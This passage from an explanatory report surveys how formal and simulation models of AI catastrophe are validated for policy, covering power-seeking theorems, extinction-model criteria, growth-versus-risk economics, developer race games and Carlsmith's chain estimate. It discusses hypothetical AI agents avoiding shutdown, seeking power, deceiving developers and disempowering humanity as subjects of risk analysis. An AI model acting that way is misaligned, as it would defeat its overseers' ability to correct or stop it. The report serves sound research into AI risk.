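# Validating formal and simulation models of advanced AI risk for policy use

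## What the models are and what it means to validate one

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to several kinds of catastrophe. People might use it to bring down a power grid or build a pathogen, and AI systems might pursue unintended aims in ways their operators could not stop. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so nobody can estimate the danger by counting past cases. Researchers instead build models, which are simplified representations, in equations or code, of how the harm could come about. Some of these models reach governments as grounds for regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced systems to model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that there is no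 consensus on what those methods are.

A formal model is a set of definitions and equations from which conclusions follow by proof or algebra. A simulation model is a program that calculates how a system changes over time, and is usually run many times with varied inputs. A quantitative risk model estimates the likelihood and size of a specified harm using algebra, simulation or both.

### Five kinds of model

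Start with a theorem about goal-directed agents. Picture an agent that can reach four end states, one by letting its operator switch it off and three by staying on. Give each end state a value at random, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, so with probability 3/4 the agent does best by staying on. (Published theorems of this type are much more general, but they also start from an assumption about the range of possible goals and derive what most of those goals favour.)

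An economic equation can be as short as dA/dt = cA^φ. Here A is the level of technology, c is a positive constant, and φ measures how strongly existing technology speeds up further progress. If φ equals 1, technology grows at a steady percentage rate. If φ is below 1, the percentage rate falls over time, and if φ is above 1, it rises so fast that A becomes infinite at a finite date. In this equation, whether AI could set off an explosion in growth depends only on the value of φ.

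Other models multiply the probabilities of the steps in a chain of events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one from a 2025 paper by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. With illustrative values of 50%, 20% and 10%, the result is 1%.

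A scenario-based quantitative risk model also estimates the size of the harm. In the method of Malcolm Murray and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues summarise, analysts pick a concrete scenario, such as a particular type of cyberattack, and estimate how often someone attempts it, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. Historical data supply the baseline, and experts then estimate the uplift, meaning the increase in an actor's success, speed or scale due to AI assistance. The output is a range for expected damage per year.

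A simulation of AI progress might start from today's pace of AI research, have AI systems take over a slightly larger share of the work each month, and use that share to set the next month's pace. Running it a few thousand times with different guesses about the strength of this feedback gives a spread of dates for, say, the full automation of AI research.

### One small model and the ways it can fail

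An invented example is small enough to check by hand. Attackers try n times a year to break into the control network of a power plant. Each attempt gets into the network with probability p, and an attacker who is inside shuts the plant down with probability q. The expected number of shutdowns a year is

S = n × p × q.

With 50 attempts, p = 10% and q = 2%, S is 0.1, or one shutdown in ten years.

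Verification means checking that the mathematics or code works as described. Suppose an analyst wants to know what happens if an AI system doubles p, but a spreadsheet error doubles it twice, so S comes out at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The analyst's assumptions about the plant may still be excellent, and anyone can find the mistake by redoing the arithmetic.

Validation means checking that the model represents the world well enough for a stated use. The model can fail even if the spreadsheet is flawless, for instance because the plant's defenders get AI tools too and p never rises. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), which deals with models of physical systems, defines validation numerically. The real quantity should lie within some tolerance of the prediction, and the tolerance depends on the model's intended use. An insurer pricing a policy for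 the plant might need S to within 20%, while a manager deciding whether to hire a security engineer might need only the order of magnitude.

Calibration means adjusting a model's inputs until the output matches data already in hand. Suppose the plant's records show 50 attempts a year and one shutdown in ten years, but nobody logged how many attempts got into the network. Then at least two settings fit the records perfectly:

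| Setting | Chance of entry (p) | Chance of shutdown after entry (q) | Shutdowns a year, past | Shutdowns a year if AI raises p to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaky network | 10% | 2% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Fragile plant | 2% | 10% | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Both settings pass verification and both are perfectly calibrated, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of five.

The analyst's ignorance of p and q is parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the right value of a number in the model. Logging the break-ins would resolve it in this case. Structural uncertainty is not knowing which variables, links or equations the model should contain. S = n × p × q has no term for defenders who adapt, and it holds the number of attempts fixed even if AI makes attacking easier. An analyst could know today's n, p and q precisely and still make a badly wrong forecast for next year. Touzet and colleagues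 draw a similar line between estimation error, which more data can usually reduce, and approximation error, which comes from the simplified form of the model. For example, collecting more points won't make a straight line fit a curved relationship.

### The standard tools

Most quantitative risk models use some combination of four techniques, and all of them fit the power plant.

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted event to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR gates. In a tree for a shutdown caused by a cyberattack, the shutdown sits above an AND gate because the attacker must both enter the network and reach the controls. Entry might sit above an OR gate because either a stolen password or an unpatched server would be enough. Analysts can use the finished tree to find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event.

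An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, here an attempted break-in, and branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works, with a probability on every branch. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. They add that such methods depend on analysts being able to list the possible failures in advance, which makes them a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings.

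Monte Carlo simulation replaces fixed inputs with probability distributions, runs the model on thousands of random draws from them and collects the results. If AI has raised p to 50% and q could lie anywhere from 1% to 5%, S ranges from 0.25 to 1.25. That range reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, because every draw uses the same equation.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities, which analysts update as evidence arrives. Suppose a new AI system is equally likely to be good at hacking, which makes p 50% and q 10%, or useless at it, which leaves them at 10% and 2%. Using the average p and the average q gives 0.9 shutdowns a year. A network in which both probabilities depend on the system's skill gives 1.3, because p and q are high in the same case. The network applies a rule that Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls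 essential to all such computations: the probability of A and B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

### Confirmed, but never proved true

Modelers have long disagreed about whether validation is possible. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors in ecology considered it essential and others considered it impossible. The best-known argument that validation is impossible comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. At the time, US agencies wanted "validated" models of groundwater and rock to show that a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe. Oreskes and her coauthors use "verify" to mean "establish as true", which is much stronger than checking the code.

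Their argument rests on the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed, because its symbols have fixed meanings and nothing outside can interfere, so people can fully verify it. A model of groundwater is open. Its builders have measured the rock in only a few places and at a different scale from the one the model uses, and the measurements themselves rest on assumptions. If the prediction fails, the modeller often cannot tell whether the main idea or one of these auxiliary assumptions is wrong. A successful prediction is also inconclusive, because other models may fit the same data, as the leaky network and the fragile plant do, and two errors may have cancelled each other out. Inferring that a model is true because its prediction matched the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as in "if it rains I will stay at home; I am at home; so it is raining."

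Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model can be confirmed, but only partially. A successful prediction raises the probability that the model is sound, and many successes under varied conditions raise it further.

Oreskes and colleagues are especially critical of calibration. Some hydrologists tuned a model on half of their data and then "verified" it on the other half. Oreskes and colleagues object that, in practice, the second comparison usually came out badly and the modellers tuned the model again, so the second half of the data was used for calibration too. They also cite a review of five studies that checked earlier forecasts from groundwater models and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Several had relied on short records that did not cover the range of conditions the system could enter. Five studies from one field is a small sample, but anyone modelling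 AI also has to work with a short record of a system that then changes.

The argument applies to the theorem about the agent with four end states. The 3/4 figure is proved, but whether training gives a real AI system goals that resemble random draws is an open empirical question that checking the proof can't answer.

Oreskes and colleagues expected their conclusion that models cannot be verified to hold for many "biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models" as well. They thought models were mainly valuable as heuristics, for asking what-if questions, finding where data are most needed, and challenging existing beliefs. Their argument against verification is logically sound, but by their own account it applies to every scientific hypothesis. It is therefore no help in telling a good model from a bad one, and no reason to doubt AI risk models in particular. Models differ in how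 much confirmation they have, and for what.

### Adequate for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, shares the worry about overconfidence but thinks that talk of "confirming the model" encourages it. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false as a full description, because they simplified it on purpose. If users treat a good match in one respect as confirming the whole model, they will trust its other outputs without warrant. Parker proposes testing the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

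She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it there achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water at given places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The model is adequate for that use if those forecasters are very likely to get the answer right when they run it in their usual way and in normal conditions. The definition includes the users, the method and the circumstances, so a model with very accurate equations can still be inadequate for explaining something to people who cannot follow them.

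*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but did not do so for some other variables.

The power plant model is also more useful for some questions than others. Both settings give the same answer about whether an AI system that raises p to 50% makes shutdowns more frequent. But they give different answers about whether shutdowns will stay below one a year, because the leaky network setting predicts 0.5 a year and the fragile plant setting predicts 2.5. A regulator who needs to know that cannot use the model until someone logs the break-ins.

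Oreskes and colleagues had already criticized a version of this idea. The Yucca Mountain analysts called a model valid if it was "adequate" for a "given purpose", which in their case was compliance with federal regulations. That leaves open whether the regulations are adequate and who decides what level of performance is acceptable. Parker's definitions do not settle this either, and a sponsor can choose a purpose so modest that almost any model meets it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard for evaluation when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. Her case comes from microbiome research, but the same problem seems likely when a ministry applies a risk model to a decision its builders never considered.

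Even so, adequacy for purpose is the more usable standard for AI risk models. Under it, an evaluator knows what to look for, and anyone who cites a model has to name the decision the model is supposed to inform.

### The missing event

Parker distinguishes direct tests, in which evaluators use the model for its purpose and see how well it does, from indirect tests, in which they see how well it does at something similar. Direct tests are sometimes unacceptable, as when testing a model of how radioactive material would drift from a local nuclear reactor would mean waiting for a breach. Scientists can check how well the model simulates other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence that the model will work at the reactor.

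Models of AI catastrophe have the same problem as reactor models, with less evidence to draw on. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk has no such record and that its near misses are poorly documented. Nobody can show that a model is valid without observing the outcomes it is supposed to help people avoid. Partial checks are still possible, such as comparing one step of a model with an experiment.

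*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI risk, defines risk by the probability of each outcome and the harm it would do. Instead of observing either directly, it uses ratings of an AI system's datasets, hardware and algorithms as proxies. The link between these ratings and actual harm therefore has to rest on something other than a record of harms.

Years without a catastrophe reveal little about which risk model is more accurate. If one model estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and another estimates 0.1%, the probability of ten years without one is about 90% under the first model and 99% under the second. Observing such a decade would therefore shift the odds between the models by less than a tenth. If a government imposes safeguards because it believes the 1% estimate, the absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence against that estimate, because the model described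 a world without those safeguards.

Risk analysts in other fields have had to estimate the risk of events that had never occurred. Paté-Cornell breaks such an event into parts and estimates each from the best available source, whether that is data on similar systems, tests, engineering models or expert judgement. When engineers designed the first nuclear power plants, the reactors in the US Navy's early submarines were the best source of experience. AI systems also have many predecessors, but their capabilities change quickly, and there is structural uncertainty about how far an earlier system's record applies to a more capable one.

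## Theorems, growth equations and race games

A proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it provides no evidence that the premises describe a real AI system. In most disputes about the models below, both sides accept the mathematics and disagree about the premises.

### Why optimal agents keep their options open

Some researchers expect highly intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals are, while others think this projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward. A discount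 rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there on:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently shut off stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

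The theorems rest on a symmetry condition, which is that the options after action X "contain a copy" of the options after action Y. This holds if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything the agent could do after Y into something it could do after X. If the condition holds and the agent cannot reach the states in question by some third route, then for any reward function, of all the versions made by shuffling its values among the states, at least as many favour X as favour Y.

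A small graph shows why. An agent can enter a permanent Off state, or it can enter a building and stay for good in room A or room B. It cares only about its long-run average reward. The designer wants it to shut down, and so assigns 5 to Off, 2 to room A and 0 to room B. There are six ways to arrange these three numbers:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Where the agent ends up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
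| 5 | 2 | 0 | Off |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | Off |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | Room A |
| 0 | 5 | 2 | Room A |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | Room B |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Room B |

Swapping the values of Off and room A turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Each arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own counterpart that favours staying on, so the shutdown arrangements can never be a majority, whatever the three numbers are. Room B adds two more arrangements in which the agent stays on, making four out of six.

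The original theorems guarantee only "at least half". In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised this to at least three-quarters for a slightly larger graph from the first paper. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately would be optimal for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, so the result is not true by definition. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and they state explicitly that this does not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They extend the argument from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources at the expense of others only as a conjecture.

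### Do trained goals resemble shuffled ones?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not support a forecast of catastrophe. That forecast requires agents that are likely to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. A theorem about avoiding shutdown explains why such agents would be hard to stop, but it doesn't show that anyone will build them. And "power" in the theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so even an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense.

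The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion in *Instrumental divergence*. He supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random and asks which choices a rational agent would then tend to make. He finds biases towards choices that leave more choices open later, leave less to chance and preserve the agent's current desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. He thinks these biases support the case for catastrophe only weakly. Thorstad reports that Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could close off options, since it leaves an agent with fewer others to interact with.

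In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network that the agent can never leave, made up of harmless states such as counting different sheep. In the small graph above, replacing Off with three such states gives the agent five places to settle, three of them in Dreamland. The agent ends up in Dreamland in three-fifths of the arrangements, and with 98 dream states it does so in 98%. If the theorems described real agents, engineers could make AI safe by adding harmless states. A defender might reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all alike and value them about equally. Thorstad agrees, but points out that this means no longer counting states, which the case for shutdown avoidance depended on.

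He also asks why it matters what a shuffled version of an agent would do. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but the person's upbringing did not make the two versions equally likely. Training likewise makes some goals more likely than others. Turner and colleagues had already noted that some shuffled versions may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they added that it may be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

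Defenders have tried to close the gap with more theorems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Its result requires only that a decision-making process be "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its target easily changes which outcome it brings about. Turner and Tadepalli find this property in many processes, including some that learn from experience. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and prove that it is then likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This answers part of Thorstad's complaint, but they still have to assume how the learned goals are distributed over situations that training did not cover.

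Turner has moved away from the original framing. A footnote in one version of the 2019 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, says that the analysis treats reward functions as descriptions of a trained agent's goals, which is only sometimes accurate. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward is, in general, not what a trained system pursues. A system rewarded for eating pizza, for example, may come to want pizza but not a reward that arrives without it. He limits the claim to a family of training methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a model of the world, so it applies less to systems that search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. He now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend.

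There is some evidence on trained goals. Thorstad cites an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys and then, in an environment full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He replies that such agents are very simple and that language models understand far more about what people want. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is decent evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do over weeks of work with real tools. Thorstad is right that counting permutations does not give the probability of a dangerous goal, but his optimism about training needs the same kind of evidence that the theorems lack.

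### What an informative model of extinction would need

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask what a formal model would have to contain before it could help settle an argument about extinction. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The weak version of their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true, or on whether an AI system could ever pursue a goal that far.

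They explain their method with the example of a rocket. Alice says that her rocket, which points at the Moon, will land there. Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help them decide who is right, but it must include the Moon's motion.

The argument about extinction has four steps. People will specify their values imperfectly. An agent with an imperfect goal has reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption kills them. Any restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent will fail, because the real world offers many ways around them. Kovarik and colleagues derive one condition from each step and add two general ones.

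| What the model needs | An example that falls short |
| --- | --- |
| Builders who chose it mainly as a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying | Chess, as a model of war between medieval kingdoms |
| No ready-made building blocks for concepts such as "human" or "harm" | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Surroundings that the agent can modify or dismantle almost anywhere | A virtual conference venue made of inert parts |
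| Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| A way around restrictions, such as other agents that react flexibly, self-copying, safeguards that are themselves part of the environment, or effects the designer did not foresee | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
| Near-optimal strategies that a team of outstanding experts could find and prove near-optimal | The real world, or a perfect simulation of it |

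The last condition, solvability, is hard to combine with the others. Experts can completely solve the graph with one Off state and two rooms, but in that graph people cannot die, objects cannot come apart, and the states have no inner structure. A perfect simulation of Earth would meet every condition except solvability. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that each condition adds complexity and that a model meeting all of them may be too complex to analyse. Experiments might not solve this problem either, since the most informative ones could require building the dangerous system. The danger could then be real but, in their word, "invisible" to current scientific methods.

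Kovarik and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not prove that a tractable model is impossible. Their conditions are also meant for evaluating a whole argument at once. A model that fails only the solvability condition can still serve as a testbed for experiments, and they allow that researchers might split the question into parts simple enough to study separately. A study of whether AI agents find ways around restrictions, for example, does not need to represent extinction, but it can't prove or disprove the full hypothesis.

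### How much risk growth is worth

Economists have mostly assumed a probability of extinction and a gain in consumption, then calculated which combinations are worth accepting, without modeling how extinction would happen.

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a utility function with two important settings. One is the value of being alive at today's level of consumption. The other is risk aversion, written γ (not the discount rate of the power theorems), which determines how quickly additional consumption loses its value. Measure consumption c in multiples of today's, so that today c = 1. Let life today be worth 6 units of utility, and let the first small increase in consumption add utility at a rate of 1. This gives

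u(c) = 6 + (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

which becomes 6 + ln c when γ = 1. The figure of 6 makes a year of life worth about six times a year's consumption, which is Jones's reading of how much people in the United States pay for small reductions in their risk of dying.

Suppose AI multiplies consumption by 10 but brings a one-off extinction risk δ, and extinction has a utility of zero. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × u(10) is greater than 6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/u(10).

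| Risk aversion γ | Utility at 10 times today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk | The same if consumption rises 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 8.30 | 28% | 43% |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

At γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, so no amount of growth justifies a risk above one-seventh. Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) has no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk. With the same beliefs about AI, someone facing a 20% risk of extinction would therefore go ahead at γ = 1 but stop at γ = 2.

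In Jones's main example, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction in each year of use, and society chooses how long to use it. With logarithmic utility, society uses AI for 40 years, becomes about 55 times richer and accepts a cumulative extinction risk of about one in three. With γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years and accepts a cumulative risk of about 4%.

The curvature γ matters much less if AI also extends lives. If AI doubles healthy lifespans as well as multiplying consumption by 10, and every year of life counts equally, the acceptable risk is 64% at γ = 1, 57% at γ = 2 and 54% at γ = 3. The figures are close because people are risking years of life to gain years of life. Jones finds the same pattern when he adds lower mortality to his model. But the calculation counts only people who are alive today. If future generations count too, and longer lives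 mean fewer births, much of the gain disappears. Whether to include medicine or future generations is a structural choice that can't be resolved by estimating γ.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build a larger model in which a benevolent planner decides for humanity whether to accept an AI takeover. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover. After a takeover, machines do all the work and computing power accumulates quickly, so consumption grows at a faster rate, which the model's user chooses and often sets at 30%. The planner values each world by adding up its discounted utility over all future years. If misaligned AI would kill everyone immediately with probability p, the planner accepts the takeover only if (1 − p) times the value of the fast-growing world exceeds the value of the slow-growing one.

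With a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the highest acceptable risk is 45% at risk aversion 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. (The text once gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the table and the later discussion both support 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner consider a risk aversion of 1.5 realistic and conclude that society should accept almost no risk.

These results fall much more steeply than Jones's, and curvature is not the only reason. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a consumption level of 1, which they describe as subsistence, and their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At risk aversion 1.5, present-day utility is then already more than 99% of the maximum, so AI has almost nothing left to offer. The same setting makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption at risk aversion 1, about 430 times at 1.5 and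 about 47,000 times at 2. Jones's figure is 6 in every case. Keeping Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but putting in Jones's value of life changes the answers a great deal:

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | The same model with Jones's value of life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

This assumption can be partly checked against economists' data on what people pay to avoid small risks of death, which support a figure much closer to 6 than to 47,000. The data don't settle the matter, because people may value the survival of humanity at more than the sum of their own lives, and Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary argument for treating a shared risk as worse than many separate ones. But in that case the answer of 0.001% comes from a judgement about how bad extinction would be, and nothing in the model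 supports that judgement. Growiec and Prettner also caution that nobody knows whether the risk aversion economists measure in individuals says anything about how much existential risk humanity should accept.

Growiec and Prettner's policy conclusion is that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". With logarithmic utility, the planner in their model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to completely eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The 87.5% is a share of consumption in the rich, fast-growing world. This result supports the claim that an effective safety measure would be worth a very high price, but the model has no equation for how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. Setting a budget from this result would also require evidence that the spending would reduce the risk.

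### Races between developers

A single planner can stop, but competing developers may not be able to. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that competitive pressure could force decision-makers to take the gamble, but their calculations include only the planner. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013) made competition the subject of *Racing to the Precipice*.

The players are teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a team finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

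Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − 0.2, which gives it a payoff of just under s − 0.2. Letting the leader win gives the follower 0.5s. The follower therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is above 0.4, so even the safest stable outcome has a 60% chance of disaster. With enmity at 1 the chance rises to 80%, and with enmity at 0.2 or below both teams can choose full safety without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

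More teams generally make the race more dangerous and, surprisingly, more information does too. Suppose two teams have full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to one-third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. This is because a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that cutting a few corners will change who wins, while a team without that information knows that it probably won't.

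The case for laboratories keeping their progress secret depends on the assumption that the teams cannot make an enforceable agreement about safety. In the example with enmity at 0.5, full safety on both sides would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both would sign such an agreement. If inspectors could verify it, openness would help. The result also depends on the balance between skill and risk-taking. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, two teams with no information about capabilities choose full safety even with full enmity.

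*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han, Luis Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, 2020) replaces calculating teams with an evolving population of developers. They race each other, either taking precautions or skipping them, and tend to copy whoever is earning more. Skipping precautions is cheaper and makes a developer faster, but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's gains.

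A simplified version for a short race with a very large prize shows how the policy conclusion changes. Unsafe developers work twice as fast as safe ones, and payoffs are measured per unit of time. Two safe developers earn 1/2 each, and two unsafe ones earn 1 − p each. When the types meet, the unsafe developer earns 2(1 − p) and the safe one almost nothing. Developers as a group do better with precautions if p is above 50%. But safe behaviour beats unsafe behaviour in a mixed population only if p is above about 83%, so that 1/2 is greater than 3(1 − p).

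Regulation therefore helps when p is between 50% and 83%, because competition leads developers to skip precautions that would leave them better off. Above 83%, developers take these precautions anyway. Below 50%, requiring them lowers developers' average payoff, the model's measure of welfare. Han and colleagues also find that in long races, under some conditions, developers are too cautious and a regulator should encourage risk-taking.

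That conclusion depends heavily on whom a setback harms. In the basic model, it harms only the developer who took the risk. Han and colleagues also analyse setbacks that hurt the other racers and report similar results, but they don't include payoffs for people outside the race. If a setback could kill bystanders, a large enough harm to them would justify regulation even when p is low. A regulator concerned with catastrophic risk should first examine the model's assumption about who is harmed.

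There is little behavioural evidence for either model. Neither paper fits its model to data on real developers, and Han and colleagues say they turned to theory partly because data on the supposed race are hard to get. Researchers could still test some components in a laboratory, for example by giving players a prize and a shared risk and checking whether they cut safety when they learn that a rival is close behind. Simulated crises with human or language-model players resemble real decisions more closely, but they add their own modelling assumptions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman prove that information makes a race more dangerous for the teams in their model, but until someone runs such tests, the claim remains a hypothesis about real developers.

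## Multiplying probabilities along a chain of events

Growiec and Prettner's model takes as an input the probability that AI will kill everyone. Chain models are meant to estimate that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the stages that lead to catastrophe.

Most chain models of AI takeover derive from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report Carlsmith wrote in 2021 at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. A health economist who writes under the name Froolow later searched the archives of two online forums for AI risk models with explicit stages and probabilities. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow reports finding only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it, which assigned different probabilities to the same stages.

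### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably accurately what gaining power over people would allow them to do. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers more than extinction.

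| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
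| This scales up until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for permanent disempowerment, for example, applies only if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" and hoped mainly to make the argument easier to debate. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five stages raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to about 2%. He quotes a footnote in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* in which low and high inputs gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%.

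In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, but Froolow could find no new stage probabilities to go with it, so readers can't tell what he changed his mind about. The total would double if he now gave 80% either to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build or to the premise that people fail to contain unsafe ones. A government might respond to the first change by funding research on safe design and to the second by preparing for emergencies.

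The chain lets critics examine one premise at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps its claims onto Carlsmith's premises, so evidence about whether AI systems develop misaligned goals, for instance, bears on a specific part of his argument.

### When stages share a cause

In the power plant example, multiplying averages gave too low an answer because both probabilities depended on the AI system's skill. With more stages, the error can become much larger. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI systems will be good at deceiving their developers. If they are, each of six stages on the way to catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If they aren't, each has a 30% chance.

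Each of the six stages has an average probability of 60%, and multiplying these averages gives a 4.7% chance of catastrophe. But the chance is 53.1% if the systems are good deceivers and 0.07% if they are not, which averages to 26.6%. Multiplying the averages therefore understates the risk by a factor of more than five.

The mistake is to keep using 60% after the first stage. If that stage happens, the systems are probably good deceivers, so the next stage becomes more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and their product is 26.6%. Carlsmith's format requires these rising numbers, but someone who considers each stage separately may still write down something close to the average.

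Dependence between events can also lower the risk. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into shutting dangerous systems down, which would make permanent disempowerment less likely than it seemed before the disaster.

### Average risk and typical risk

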